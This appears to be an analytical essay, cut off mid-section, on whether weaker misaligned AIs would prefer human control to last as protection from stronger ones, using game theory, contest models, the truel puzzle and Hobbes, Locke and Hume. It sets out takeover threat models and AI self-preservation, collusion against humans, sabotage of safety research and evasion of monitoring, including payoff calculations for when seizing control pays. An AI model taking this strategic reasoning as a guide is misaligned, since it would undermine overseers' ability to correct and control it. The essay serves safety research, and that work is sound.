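# Would weaker misaligned AIs want human control to last as protection from stronger ones?

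## The question and the background it needs

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such systems could differ widely in their goals and capabilities. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI is about what happens if they become able to escape human control, and it often treats them as one side in a contest with humanity. But a less capable system might fare worse if a more capable one dominated the world than if humans still restrained both. If so, it would have a reason to want human control to last, even without any loyalty to humans.

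Suppose one country has three AI systems. The most capable, A, does research for a large AI developer, and its training unintentionally gave it the goal of running as many calculations of a certain kind as it can. B, which is somewhat less capable, manages investments and aims to increase the total in one set of accounts. C, the least capable, runs a public archive and aims to keep it growing forever. All three goals require computing hardware, electricity and money, and whatever one system uses is unavailable to the others. For now, humans decide how these resources are divided. C has its servers because a library pays for them, and if A tried to seize them, A's developer would shut A down.

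If human control ends, only B and C limit what A can take. B might keep some of its resources if it is close enough to A in capability that A would lose a lot in a fight. C keeps its servers only as long as A has no use for them. A stands to gain, while C loses its protection. C also escapes a danger, because the people who protected its servers might one day have discovered its goal and retrained it.

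Saying that C "prefers" or "expects" something describes how the system ranks outcomes and acts on that ranking. The question doesn't depend on whether C has feelings.

### Misalignment, control and capability

Ordinary training can produce misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even when the rewarded behaviour is what the developers hoped for, they know little about why the system produced it.

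Very different goals could therefore lie behind the same good behaviour. *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if training in effect draws each system's goals at random from the many compatible with good performance, two misaligned systems will probably have different goals. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how likely similar goals are, and suggests that developers could make them less likely by varying the training data between models. Similar goals would matter for C, because it would have nothing to fear from A's success if A also happened to want the archive to grow.

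Human control is the power of people and their institutions to monitor, correct, retrain, replace or shut down AI systems. It comes in degrees. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. This is easy when a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and hard when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Human control supports what may be called a human-enforced order, which is the rules and restraints on all AI systems that last only because humans enforce them. This order includes both the rule that keeps A away from C's servers and the rule that lets engineers inspect C.

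The capability gap between two AI systems is the difference in their power to achieve their aims against opposition. The definition includes opposition because, as Carlsmith observes, whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the constraints and resistance a system meets as well as on its own abilities. "Weaker" and "strongest" describe a system's rank in capability, so the strongest system one year can be a weaker one the next, after a developer releases a stronger successor.

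More power helps with almost any goal. A's calculations, B's accounts and C's archive would all be safer if nobody could take away the hardware or switch off the system. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In its standard form, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, it holds that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this conclusion does not follow. An agent usually has several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them, so it may not seek power even when power would be useful.

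Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the thesis into decision-theoretic terms and finds at least some truth in it. But we cannot always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its final goals, and the thesis predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A may be such an agent, but C is not. We can therefore predict C's behaviour much less precisely from the reasoning that makes A look dangerous, and C might settle for secure control of a few servers.

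### The common-obstacle argument and the contrary claim

If power is useful to every misaligned AI, an alliance among them can seem natural. Humans would stop A, B and C from taking what they could use. Even if the three might later come into conflict, each gains from removing human control first, and they are more likely to succeed together. This is the common-obstacle argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences, systems far beyond any human in ability, with different goals, sharing the world with humanity. He holds that their obvious equilibrium is to cooperate with each other and not with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also defends this conclusion.

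According to the contrary claim, human control is an obstacle to every misaligned AI, but not every one of them would gain from its removal. Human control holds C back somewhat, but it also holds back A, which, once free, could do more damage to C's archive than the library or the regulators ever would. If C expects to achieve less of its goal under A than under humans, then C does better while human control lasts, even if it is as misaligned as A and as indifferent to people. The claim fails if C can count on A to leave it a good share after the humans are gone, and in Yudkowsky's scenario the AIs do divide the gains among themselves. Much of the disagreement is about whether a weak AI could rely on a strong one's promise.

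The question may have received little attention partly because of where discussions start. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), for example, examines what follows if a misaligned AGI has the capacity to dominate humanity. A discussion that starts with an AI that powerful can leave out weaker ones.

### Earlier statements of the idea

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith argues that there is a substantial risk of AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. He put the probability at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. He allows for weaker systems in a single remark, in a section on competition for power, where he writes that misaligned systems seeking power "would be competing for power with humans (and with each other)". He adds that a given misaligned system might have to contend with others that have different aims, or might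 perhaps cooperate with them, and that the dynamics could become quite complex.

Carlsmith makes the remark to show that a catastrophe does not require one AI to rule the world, and he does not ask which side a weaker system would take. He compares humans' position to that of chimpanzees. No single person or institution governs the earth, and humans compete with one another all the time, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. This is a fair warning against taking comfort from rivalry among AIs. But the comparison leaves out the feature that matters most to C, since chimpanzees never had humans under their control and no weaker group of humans ever relied on them for protection.

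*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, comes closer by asking whether humans would be safer among several powerful AIs than under one. In Wu's worst case, AIs run the world, use humans as slaves for a while, and later do not care whether famine or disease kills them. Under a single ruling AI, human survival depends on that AI's decision. With several, Wu argues, one may judge that human extinction would benefit its rivals more than itself, and may try to prevent it to keep them from pulling ahead. An AI might also deal with its rivals before turning on the less powerful humans, who could use the time to recover some strength.

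Here an AI shields humans from another AI purely out of self-interest, which is the core of the contrary claim. But Wu's humans have already lost control, and the obstructing AI preserves only their existence. Wu also defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no AI can destroy or control another, so the obstructing AI doesn't need a protector. Its concern is falling behind, while C could lose everything. Wu gives the suggestion only a few sentences, as something that may happen, and does not work out when human extinction would favour a rival.

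Elsewhere in the dissertation, Wu argues that being ahead is seldom enough for dominance, which depends on the size of the gap. The United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union and still did not come to dominate it. A leader needs time to turn a breakthrough into control, and its rivals can usually find a way to resist before the leader has built the means to conquer them. Wu allows that a breakthrough can be decisive when only one side has it, as when Europeans with ships and guns overran peoples who had neither. If this is right, a system close behind the leader, like B, might be able to protect itself without human help, and the case for wanting human control to last would be strongest for systems far behind.

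### Preferring, refraining and defending

The claim that a weaker AI wants human control to last can mean that the AI prefers this outcome, that it refrains from attacking human control, or that it helps to defend human control. One of these can easily be true without the others, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the rest.

C prefers that control last if it ranks a future with human control above one without it. C may hold this preference without acting on it, because it may believe that its own conduct makes no difference to the outcome, or may leave the work of restraining A to others. The preference also has to be for control that covers C itself. C would be best off under strict oversight of A and B and none of itself, but the same institutions inspect all three, so if C weakens them to protect itself, it also weakens its protection from A.

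C refrains if it passes up chances to disable monitoring or to help A do so. Such restraint is weak evidence of any preference, since a system that expects to lose and fears detection will also refrain. Carlsmith makes the related point that more capable systems are better at forecasting which attempts people will detect, so the absence of visible misbehaviour can mislead.

Defending requires the most from C. C might report A's plans, point out security holes, or refuse to overlook faults in A's work when engineers use C to check it. All of this takes effort, and some of it could lead people to examine C more closely.

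Redwood Research's essay describes a fictional scenario in which the difference decides the outcome. In March 2028 an AI company is running a misaligned model, CoCo-Q, which recognises that it has no reasonable chance of overpowering the company, let alone humanity. It never attempts a takeover, but it sabotages safety research in small ways, especially work that might expose its misalignment or change its goals. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and that leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q does nothing to defend human control against its successor, which probably does not share its goals.

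The essay proposes that the company could have prevented this by giving money to a foundation that furthers CoCo-Q's interests. In return, CoCo-Q would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and disclose the vulnerabilities it knew of. If this is right, a weaker AI may be open to defending human control, but people have to make it an offer it finds credible.

### How much direct work exists

Redwood Research also comes closest to stating the weaker AI's choice in general terms. It describes something like a coalitional game, in which the result depends on who teams up with whom. An early misaligned AI can side with the humans or with the later AI that will make it obsolete. The humans have the advantage of already existing, so they can negotiate openly with the early AI. C's position is rather different because A already exists too and could make C an offer of its own.

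*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that an AI doing such work is helping to create its own replacement, a model whose goals are unlikely to match its own. One commenter reports a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all of them misaligned, declined to start a runaway cycle of improvement because they did not expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligences. Humans play the AIs in such exercises, so the outcome shows how people in that role see the incentives, but it shows little about real systems. Another commenter doubts that AIs would keep refusing, since each may reason that another company's AI will do the work anyway.

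There is even less formal work on the question. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models when an AI would confront humans, and mentions the case of several AIs only as a possible extension, in which the AIs might collude against humans or humans might play them off against each other. It also raises the possibility that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans early to get ahead of the other, which counts against the contrary claim. A full analysis would need the payoffs for every combination of choices, but the paper calls such interactions difficult to formalise and does not model them.

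The rest of the case therefore has to come from related subjects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that several reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble arguments in neorealism, the school of international relations that traces rivalry between states to the lack of any authority above them. AI systems do have such an authority for now. Small states beside a great power and minorities under an empire have also had to consider what would happen to them if a stronger party's protection ended, and historians can say what many of them did. Their protectors could tax, conscript or abandon them, but the people who protect C could also rewrite its goals, which none of those protectors could do.

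## The argument in premises and numbers

The argument that a weaker AI would want human control to last has six premises:

1. AI systems differ in capability, and their goals conflict.
2. Without human control, the strongest AI would dominate the weaker ones.
3. Human control holds the strongest AI back.
4. A weaker AI keeps more under human control than it would get without it.
5. No other arrangement open to the weaker AI serves it better.
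6. The weaker AI's support is pivotal, which means that it decides whether human control lasts.

The first three premises explain why the fourth might be true, but they don't guarantee it. If engineers were certain to discover C's goal and retrain it, C would lose everything under human control and have nothing worse to fear from A. The fourth premise could also be true without the second. A, B and C might be so close in capability that none could dominate, and C could still lose its servers in the fighting once nobody kept the peace. Showing that no AI would dominate therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

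The fifth premise covers C's other options. A might offer C a share in return for its help, or the AIs might agree on rules and enforce them without humans. If either would leave C better off than human control does, C has no reason to stay with the humans, no matter how badly it would fare if A took over without a deal.

The number of premises the claim needs depends on whether it says that C would prefer human control, refrain from undermining it, or defend it. The first four are enough for C to prefer human control to a takeover by A. For C to refrain, the premise about other arrangements must also hold, because a good enough offer from A would give C a reason to help disable the monitoring. C's conduct must also matter at least a little, because if A will win or lose whatever C does, C might as well accept a small favour for helping. For C to defend human control, its support must be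 pivotal, since C gets nothing for the effort and risk unless its help changes the outcome or people reward it.

### When backing human control pays

We can measure C's success on a scale from 0, where the archive is gone, to 1, where the archive has every resource C could use. Suppose control will certainly end unless C supports it. C should then back human control if

h(1 − r)k + (1 − h)d > a

Here *h* is the chance that control holds when C backs it, and *r* is the chance that people then retrain C or shut it down anyway. If they do neither, C reaches a share *k* of its aims. If control fails even though C backed it, C gets *d*. On the right-hand side, *a* is what C gets if it does not back control and control ends.

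Suppose control has a 60 per cent chance of holding, and humans have a 50 per cent chance of catching C if it does. If C is not caught, it achieves a tenth of its aims, and A leaves nothing to a system that opposed it. Then h = 0.6, r = 0.5, k = 0.1 and d = 0, and the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03. C should back the humans only if it expects to achieve less than 3 per cent of its aims once they are gone.

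Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, and the example only shows how they combine. The value of human control to C shrinks quickly because the first three quantities are multiplied together. Cutting the chance of retraining from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the left side only to 0.054, and letting C reach three-tenths of its aims instead raises it to 0.09. If people are certain to catch C, the left side is zero whatever the other two figures are.

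The result also depends on the assumption that A punishes C for siding with humans. If A treats C the same either way, *d* equals *a*, and the condition reduces to (1 − r)k > a, which no longer includes the chance that control holds. In the example, C then backs the humans whenever it expects less than 0.05 from A. The same condition determines whether C prefers that human control last, since that preference compares how C fares under humans and under A, without the risk of choosing the losing side. If C expects 0.04 from A and A would punish it for resisting, C prefers human control but still does better by not defending it.

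### How the capability gap enters

The capability gap most directly affects the payoff *a*. Economists describe fights over resources with contest success functions. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, defines these as functions that give each side's probability of winning or losing based on the efforts made. The older form, which Gordon Tullock introduced, depends only on the ratio of the efforts. If one side's effort is four times the other's, its probability of winning is 4^m times the other's, where the exponent m measures how decisive superiority is.

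If A is four times as capable as C and both put everything into the contest, C's share is 1/(1 + 4^m). This is 0.2 when m = 1 and about 0.015 when m = 3. C expects 0.03 from backing the humans, so it should side with them when m is above about 2.5. The same calculation for other capability gaps gives the following shares.

| A's capability as a multiple of C's | C's share at m = 1 | at m = 2 | at m = 3 | m at which C breaks even |
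|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.5 |

If B is half as capable as A, it would side with humans only if superiority were extremely decisive. C, with a tenth of A's capability, would do so under much milder conditions. But even a tenfold gap isn't enough at m = 1, where C would still expect 9 per cent of everything and would do better without humans. A large gap therefore supports the argument only if being ahead also lets A take most of everything.

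Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out a weakness of the ratio form. A side that makes no effort loses everything, however little its opponent spends. He proposes an alternative based on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under this form, a side that gives up still keeps something, because the victor has to spend resources to find and extract all the spoils. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, while the second does best to spend nothing and keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize.

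On the figures above, C would have no reason to back the humans if it could expect 6.7 per cent by surrendering to A. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit fights on open ground, where both sides have full information and weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who tires or has other things to do. A could easily find a library's servers in a known building, but copies of C scattered over thousands of rented machines might not be worth the effort of removing.

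The difference form is also worse for C when both sides grow stronger. Suppose we set it so that efforts of 1 and 4 leave the weaker side with 4.7 per cent. If both sides then double their efforts, to 2 and 8, the weaker side keeps only about 0.25 per cent. In the ratio form, its share would not change. So if A and C become more capable at the same rate, C's prospects could stay the same or nearly vanish, depending on which form describes conflict between AIs.

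### What the inequality leaves out

Hirshleifer allows success in a contest to be read as either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it. C would value a 20 per cent share and a 20 per cent chance of everything equally only if it were risk-neutral, meaning it cared only about the average outcome. A risk-averse AI would prefer the safe share, and its risk aversion would also affect which deals it would accept from humans.

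The choice of reading matters even more for an AI with modest goals. Suppose C needs only a few servers and reaches 90 per cent of its aims under humans when they don't catch it. Backing humans is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the winner of a fight with A takes everything, C could expect only 0.2 against A at m = 1, so it has a strong reason to side with humans. But if A left C with 20 per cent of the world's hardware, C would have far more than it needs, so *a* would be close to 1 and C would have hardly any reason to side with humans.

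The inequality also treats the end of human control as certain if C turns against it. A real attempt might fail, and people would then probably shut C down. If an attempt succeeds half the time and C gets nothing when it fails, turning against the humans is worth half of *a*, and the break-even point for a fourfold gap falls from m = 2.5 to about 2. Fighting also destroys resources. If a third of the hardware is lost, C's share is worth a third less. Both corrections make human control more attractive to C.

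But C's support may make only a small difference to the outcome, in which case C has much less reason to defend human control, even though it prefers it just as strongly. Suppose control has a 55 per cent chance of holding if C stands aside and a 60 per cent chance if C helps. By standing aside, C still benefits from human protection if control holds and avoids A's revenge if it fails. With the other figures unchanged, C does better by helping only if it expects less than about 0.006 from A, compared with 0.03 before. At a fourfold gap, m would have to be about 3.7.

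### The paradox of power

All these shares assume that A puts all its resources into fighting C. But A would rather run its calculations, and it can't use the same resources for both. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that this tradeoff often helps the weaker side. Poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle, so they often end up closer to their richer opponents than they began. However, the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough.

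Suppose A starts with 80 units of resources and C with 20. Each divides its units between fighting and production. What they produce goes into one pool, which they divide through a contest in the ratio form. At m = 1, C does best to put all 20 units into fighting. A's best reply is to put in only about 25, because beyond that the loss from shrinking the pool would outweigh the gain from a larger share. C ends up with about 45 per cent of the pool, although it started with a fifth of the resources.

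At m = 3, A fights harder and spends about 31 units. C still gets 21 per cent of the pool, or roughly 10 of the original 100 units. C got only 1.5 per cent under the simpler formula, because A used its whole fourfold advantage there. At m = 4, C's share falls to about 15 per cent, below its starting share of one fifth, so the exception applies.

This is a serious objection to the premise that C keeps more under human control. On the earlier figures, C should not back the humans if it can expect to win even a tenth of everything by fighting. But the example leaves out later periods. If A could destroy C permanently, it would gain C's share in all of them, so it would have reason to commit far more resources at the start. C would also need a way to fight that A could not disable in advance, and a system that runs a public archive may not have one.

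Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others got a random new one each round. The researchers tested whether subjects would follow the Nash solution, in which each side makes its best reply to the other, or would hold back from conflict so that the two together earned more. They also tested whether the poorer side narrowed the gap with the richer one.

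The results supported the paradox of power and overwhelmingly favoured the Nash solution over the cooperative one. The subjects drifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so with fixed partners than with changing ones, and by the sixteenth round their choices were further from the Nash solution than their choices overall. Durham and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning to cooperate. If AIs that deal with each other for a long time learned the same thing, the world without humans would be less dangerous for C. But the subjects were people, and the exception to the paradox depends on how decisive a conflict between AIs would be, which the experiments do not settle.

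### Coalitions of two against one

Humans are also a party to the contest, and a weak third party can have more influence than its strength suggests. In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory that predicts which members of a group of three will team up, based on their relative strength. If the strengths are 4, 3 and 2, any two players together outweigh the third, so the weakest has as much to offer an ally as the strongest. The theory predicts that the two weaker players will combine. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, the two weaker players cannot win even together, and the theory predicts no coalition.

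The psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff tested these predictions in 1957 by having groups of three play a board game with unequal weights. Vinacke (1963), in *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, reports that in such experiments the players with weights of 3 and 2 regularly allied against the player with 4. He explains the appeal of this alliance with an example in which each player receives points equal to its weight, and any two can earn two more by allying. If the weaker two split this bonus equally, the middle player rises to 4, level with the strongest, and the weakest rises to 3. Contrary to the theory, alliances also formed in between a sixth and three-fifths of the games in which one player could beat the other two together.

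The theory's prediction for A, C and the humans depends on who is strongest. While the humans are strongest, for example with 4 to A's 3, A and C should combine against them, which is the common-obstacle argument on a small scale. Once A has overtaken the humans, for example if A has 4, the humans 3 and C 2, C and the humans should combine against A, as the contrary claim holds. If A becomes stronger than C and the humans together, C's help no longer makes a difference.

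But C has to look further ahead than the players of a board game. If it helps A remove the humans, it is left alone with a stronger A and has no third party to turn to. If it helps the humans defeat A, it is left alone with them, and they may retrain it. Being able to tip the balance therefore doesn't by itself settle which side C should take, which again depends on whether A or the humans would leave it with more.

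Vinacke's 1963 experiment is better evidence for the common-obstacle argument. He had 60 men and 60 women play in groups of three, with each group competing against another for money. Members had votes in proportion to their weights, and they voted on their group's move and on how to divide half of any prize. Most of the 40 groups agreed on a three-way alliance in more than half of their games, usually without regard to differences in weight. In the earlier board game, where the three members played only against each other, just two of 30 male groups ever agreed on such an alliance.

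An outside opponent led unequal rivals to cooperate in the experiment, and misaligned AIs might regard humanity as such an opponent. But the experimenter paid out every prize and gave half of it to the members by a fixed rule. No strong player could keep the others' money after the win, whereas C would have nobody to make A share the gains.

### The three-way duel

A classic puzzle describes what a weak party should do while two stronger ones are still fighting. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project traces it to a 1946 puzzle collection. SWI-Prolog's *Truel, or duel among three opponents* describes a version with three shooters who each want to be the only survivor and who hit their targets with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They fire in turn, the weakest first, and each may miss on purpose.

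The weakest shooter's best move is to fire into the air (Futility Closet, 2010). If it killed the middle shooter, the perfect shooter would kill it on the next turn. If it killed the perfect shooter, the middle shooter would fire at it first and win with a probability of 6/7. If it fires into the air, the middle shooter fires at the perfect shooter, who is the greater danger, and hits with a probability of 2/3. The weakest then has the first shot in a duel with the middle shooter, which it wins with a probability of 3/7. If the middle shooter misses, the perfect shooter kills the middle shooter, and the weakest has a 1/3 chance of hitting the perfect shooter before being fired at.

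The weakest therefore survives with probability (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40 per cent. The middle shooter survives with probability 24/63 and the perfect shot with 14/63. The weakest's chance would fall to about 31 per cent if it opened by aiming at the perfect shot, and to about 26 per cent if it opened by aiming at the middle shooter.

If C is the weakest shooter, the puzzle supports staying out of the fight more than defending the humans. C should not help A against the humans, since it would then face A alone, and it should not help the humans finish off A either. C gains from their rivalry, so it does best to let the rivalry continue. A weak AI that did this would look harmless to its overseers but would not help them.

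However, the advice depends heavily on the rules. If the perfect shot fires first, it kills the middle shooter, and the weakest gets a single shot with a one-in-three chance of hitting. This is closer to a sudden takeover by A, in which C has no time to stand aside while its rivals weaken each other. If a random draw decides who fires next, missing on purpose no longer helps, and the weakest should aim at the strongest. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the weakest wins with a probability of 0.37, against 0.30 for the strongest, because both of the others fire at the strongest. Under these rules, C should join the humans against A. If the shooters only want to survive and don't mind others surviving, all three can miss every time.

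The puzzle also favors C, the weakest, in the final duel, where C always shoots first and has a fair chance of hitting. An AI that had just defeated humanity might not give C a shot.

### A model with only one AI

A rival affects whether an AI should overthrow humans, even if the AI would certainly succeed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* examines when a single AI should do so. In its model, the AI receives one unit of reward per period, and in each period there is a fixed chance that people will shut it down for good. The AI can remove this risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but causes a one-time loss of reward. The AI also discounts the future, so a unit of reward in the next period is worth slightly less to it than one now.

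With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period and a discount factor of 0.99, submitting to human control is worth about 50.25 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so the AI should do it if that loss is below 48.75 units. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, should seize control only if the loss is below about 3.74 units. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 should never seize control, even if the risk of shutdown is 50 per cent.

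The AI earns the 99 units if nobody threatens it after the humans are gone. If a stronger rival instead has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it in each period, the takeover is worth about 49.75 units before any cost, which is less than the 50.25 from submitting. A rival only as dangerous as the humans were is enough to remove the gain, because the AI has just exchanged one threat for another. However, a takeover in this model makes the AI's income safer without making it larger, so an AI that also expected to gain resources would accept more risk from a rival.

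The model also includes the humans' choice. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people who know this should shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. If it would lose by fighting, both sides can leave each other alone. According to the paper, an AI that is properly aligned or sufficiently constrained would meet this second condition. But the result depends only on the AI's payoffs, so C could meet the condition because it fears A, while still fully misaligned. To rely on this, people would have to know that C would lose by fighting, and according to the paper, checking an advanced system's incentives may be computationally intractable.

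C's restraint would not protect the humans from A. The paper conjectures, without proof, that a single AI with nothing to lose from seizing power could destabilise a world where every other AI preferred peace.

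## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign when the parties are unequal

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would end up at war with one another. In later chapters, he argued that they should all submit to a ruler strong enough to frighten every one of them. His argument appeals mainly to self-interest, so it could also apply to an AI that cares nothing for humans. But it assumes that people are roughly equal, and A, B and C are not.

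### From rough equality to war

Hobbes accepts that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he argues that these differences never put anyone out of danger. The weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same threat. He thinks people are even closer in mental ability, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at much the same rate. He makes an exception for science, meaning skill in reasoning from general rules, which he thinks very few people have. A's job is research, so its lead over C may be largest in this skill.

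Because people are about equal, they have equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners must then expect the same. The most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody is strong enough to be a threat. Even those who would be content with little have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and would eventually overwhelm anyone who only defended themselves.

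The result is a war of everyone against everyone, even if the fighting isn't constant. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. As long as nobody can be sure of peace, people have little reason to farm, build or trade, and they own only what they can seize and hold. In the earlier example of A and C, C put all its resources into fighting and produced nothing.

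### Why promises need a common power

Hobbes argues in *Of The First And Second Naturall Lawes, And Of Contracts* that reason requires people to give up the right to take whatever they can, provided that others do so too. Everyone would be better off if they all did this, but anyone who did it alone would become prey. Promises don't solve the problem, because whoever keeps their side first has no assurance that the other will follow. Without a common power to compel both sides, the agreement becomes void as soon as either has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

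Alliances don't solve the problem either. When only a few people join together, a small addition to the other side is enough to defeat them. A larger group may beat a common enemy, but afterwards its members' interests diverge and they go back to fighting one another. This counts against the common-obstacle argument, because defeating the humans would also remove what held the AIs together.

Hobbes concludes that each person should make a covenant with every other. Each gives up the right to govern themselves and authorises one person or assembly, the sovereign, to act for them, on condition that everyone else does the same. The sovereign promises nothing. It can use its subjects' combined strength to punish anyone who breaks an agreement, so people can safely keep their side before the other party does.

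An objector, whom Hobbes calls the Fool, asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it, especially if they could gain a kingdom. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that a person who openly breaks agreements can keep allies only while those allies don't see the danger. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win a kingdom either, and one who did would teach others to try the same. This answer also relies on rough equality, because if A could hold the world's hardware without allies, it wouldn't need a reputation for keeping its word.

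### When the weakest cannot kill the strongest

Suppose that C cannot destroy A by any plot. Unlike a person, who has one body, A might run as many copies in several countries, and C would have to disable them all. C then has even more reason than Hobbes's people to want a common power over both of them. But A no longer has a reason to agree, because it has little to fear from C and a sovereign would only stop it from taking what it could otherwise have.

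The argument can still work, because the weaker parties can also combine. A might be stronger than B, C or the humans separately but weaker than all of them together. They could then set up a sovereign without A's consent. In Hobbes's account, anyone who refuses to accept the majority's choice of sovereign remains at war with the rest, who may destroy them without injustice. A would have to submit out of fear. The argument therefore requires that the weaker parties together be able to overpower the strongest, even if none of them could do so alone.

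If A is stronger than everyone else combined, the others can't create a sovereign above it. Hobbes writes that when people are plainly too weak to defend themselves even when united, each may try to survive as they think best, by fleeing or submitting to the enemy, as a small company of soldiers may when surprised by an army. For C, this would mean hiding from A or accepting A's terms.

Hobbes gives two further reasons why the strong might accept peace. First, without a government, people discover who is stronger only by fighting, so the stronger person may not know it. Second, people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should treat the others as equals even if nature made them unequal. Neither reason helps C much against a rival with an obvious lead. Developers regularly test AI systems and publish many of the results, so A and C could estimate the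 gap without fighting, although test scores may not predict who would win a conflict.

In chapter 21, Hobbes writes that subjects must obey a sovereign only as long as it has the power to protect them. This holds even if they have all authorised it, because they cannot give up the right to protect themselves when nobody else can. The argument therefore depends on enforcement. If humans could no longer shut A down, they could no longer protect C, and C would lose its Hobbesian reason to accept their rule.

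### Locke's objection

John Locke doubted that an absolute ruler makes anyone safe. In section 93 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he grants that an absolute monarch's subjects have laws and judges to settle disputes with one another, but argues that nothing protects them from the monarch. He adds that a monarch may keep the peace among subjects for profit rather than out of love, just as an owner stops working animals from injuring each other. People who accept this arrangement, he writes, guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions". Many readers take the passage as a reply to Hobbes, although Locke doesn't name him there.

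The remark about working animals fits C rather well, since the library protects C's servers only because it finds the archive useful. Locke's remedy is to give lawmaking power to a collective body whose members must obey the laws they make. C has no place in any such body, and the people who make the rules for AI systems do not have to undergo retraining.

Hobbes concedes that subjects are at the mercy of a ruler's passions, but holds that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. He also argues that rulers gain nothing from weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. He adds that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign must submit to a greater power that can do so, which would raise the same worry.

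The claim that a ruler's strength depends on his subjects' strength applies poorly to AI. A king who ruins his farmers loses their harvest. But if engineers retrained C to care for the archive only as long as people wanted it, the library would still have its archive, possibly a better one. People can remove C's goal without losing C's work, so their interest in keeping C productive does not protect that goal.

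The comparison with civil war is more convincing. Locke also argues that a person is much worse off exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others than to the wills of 100,000 separate men. This is plausible if the separate men are about equally strong, but much less so if one of them is as dangerous as the commander. C is in that position because without the humans it would face A. It has to choose between two of Locke's lions, the humans and A, and the humans currently let it keep its servers. Locke gives C good reason not to think itself safe under human control, but he doesn't show that C would be safer without it. If C accepted A as its ruler for fear of B, it would be making the mistake Locke describes.

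### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist, or to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He concludes that people should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them. The creatures could have no property, because they would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it. Hume thinks people follow rules of justice because the rules are useful to society, and the strong would have no use for rules that protected such creatures from them.

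If A is far enough ahead, C is in the position of Hume's creatures. Hume expected human compassion to soften their treatment, but A may have no compassion. While human control lasts, however, C can make its resentment felt by reporting A to the engineers, who can shut A down. So C doesn't have to be A's equal to give A a reason to leave C's servers alone, as long as C has access to someone who can punish A.

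Hume's reasoning also applies to how humans treat C. If C cannot make people feel its resentment, on his account they owe it no justice and may retrain it whenever this suits them. They might still treat it gently, but that might not include leaving its goal alone. Humans could also become the weak creatures. If A grew so powerful that humans could not harm it, they would depend on its goodwill as much as C did, and reporting A to them would achieve nothing.

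### Buchanan on disarming between unequals

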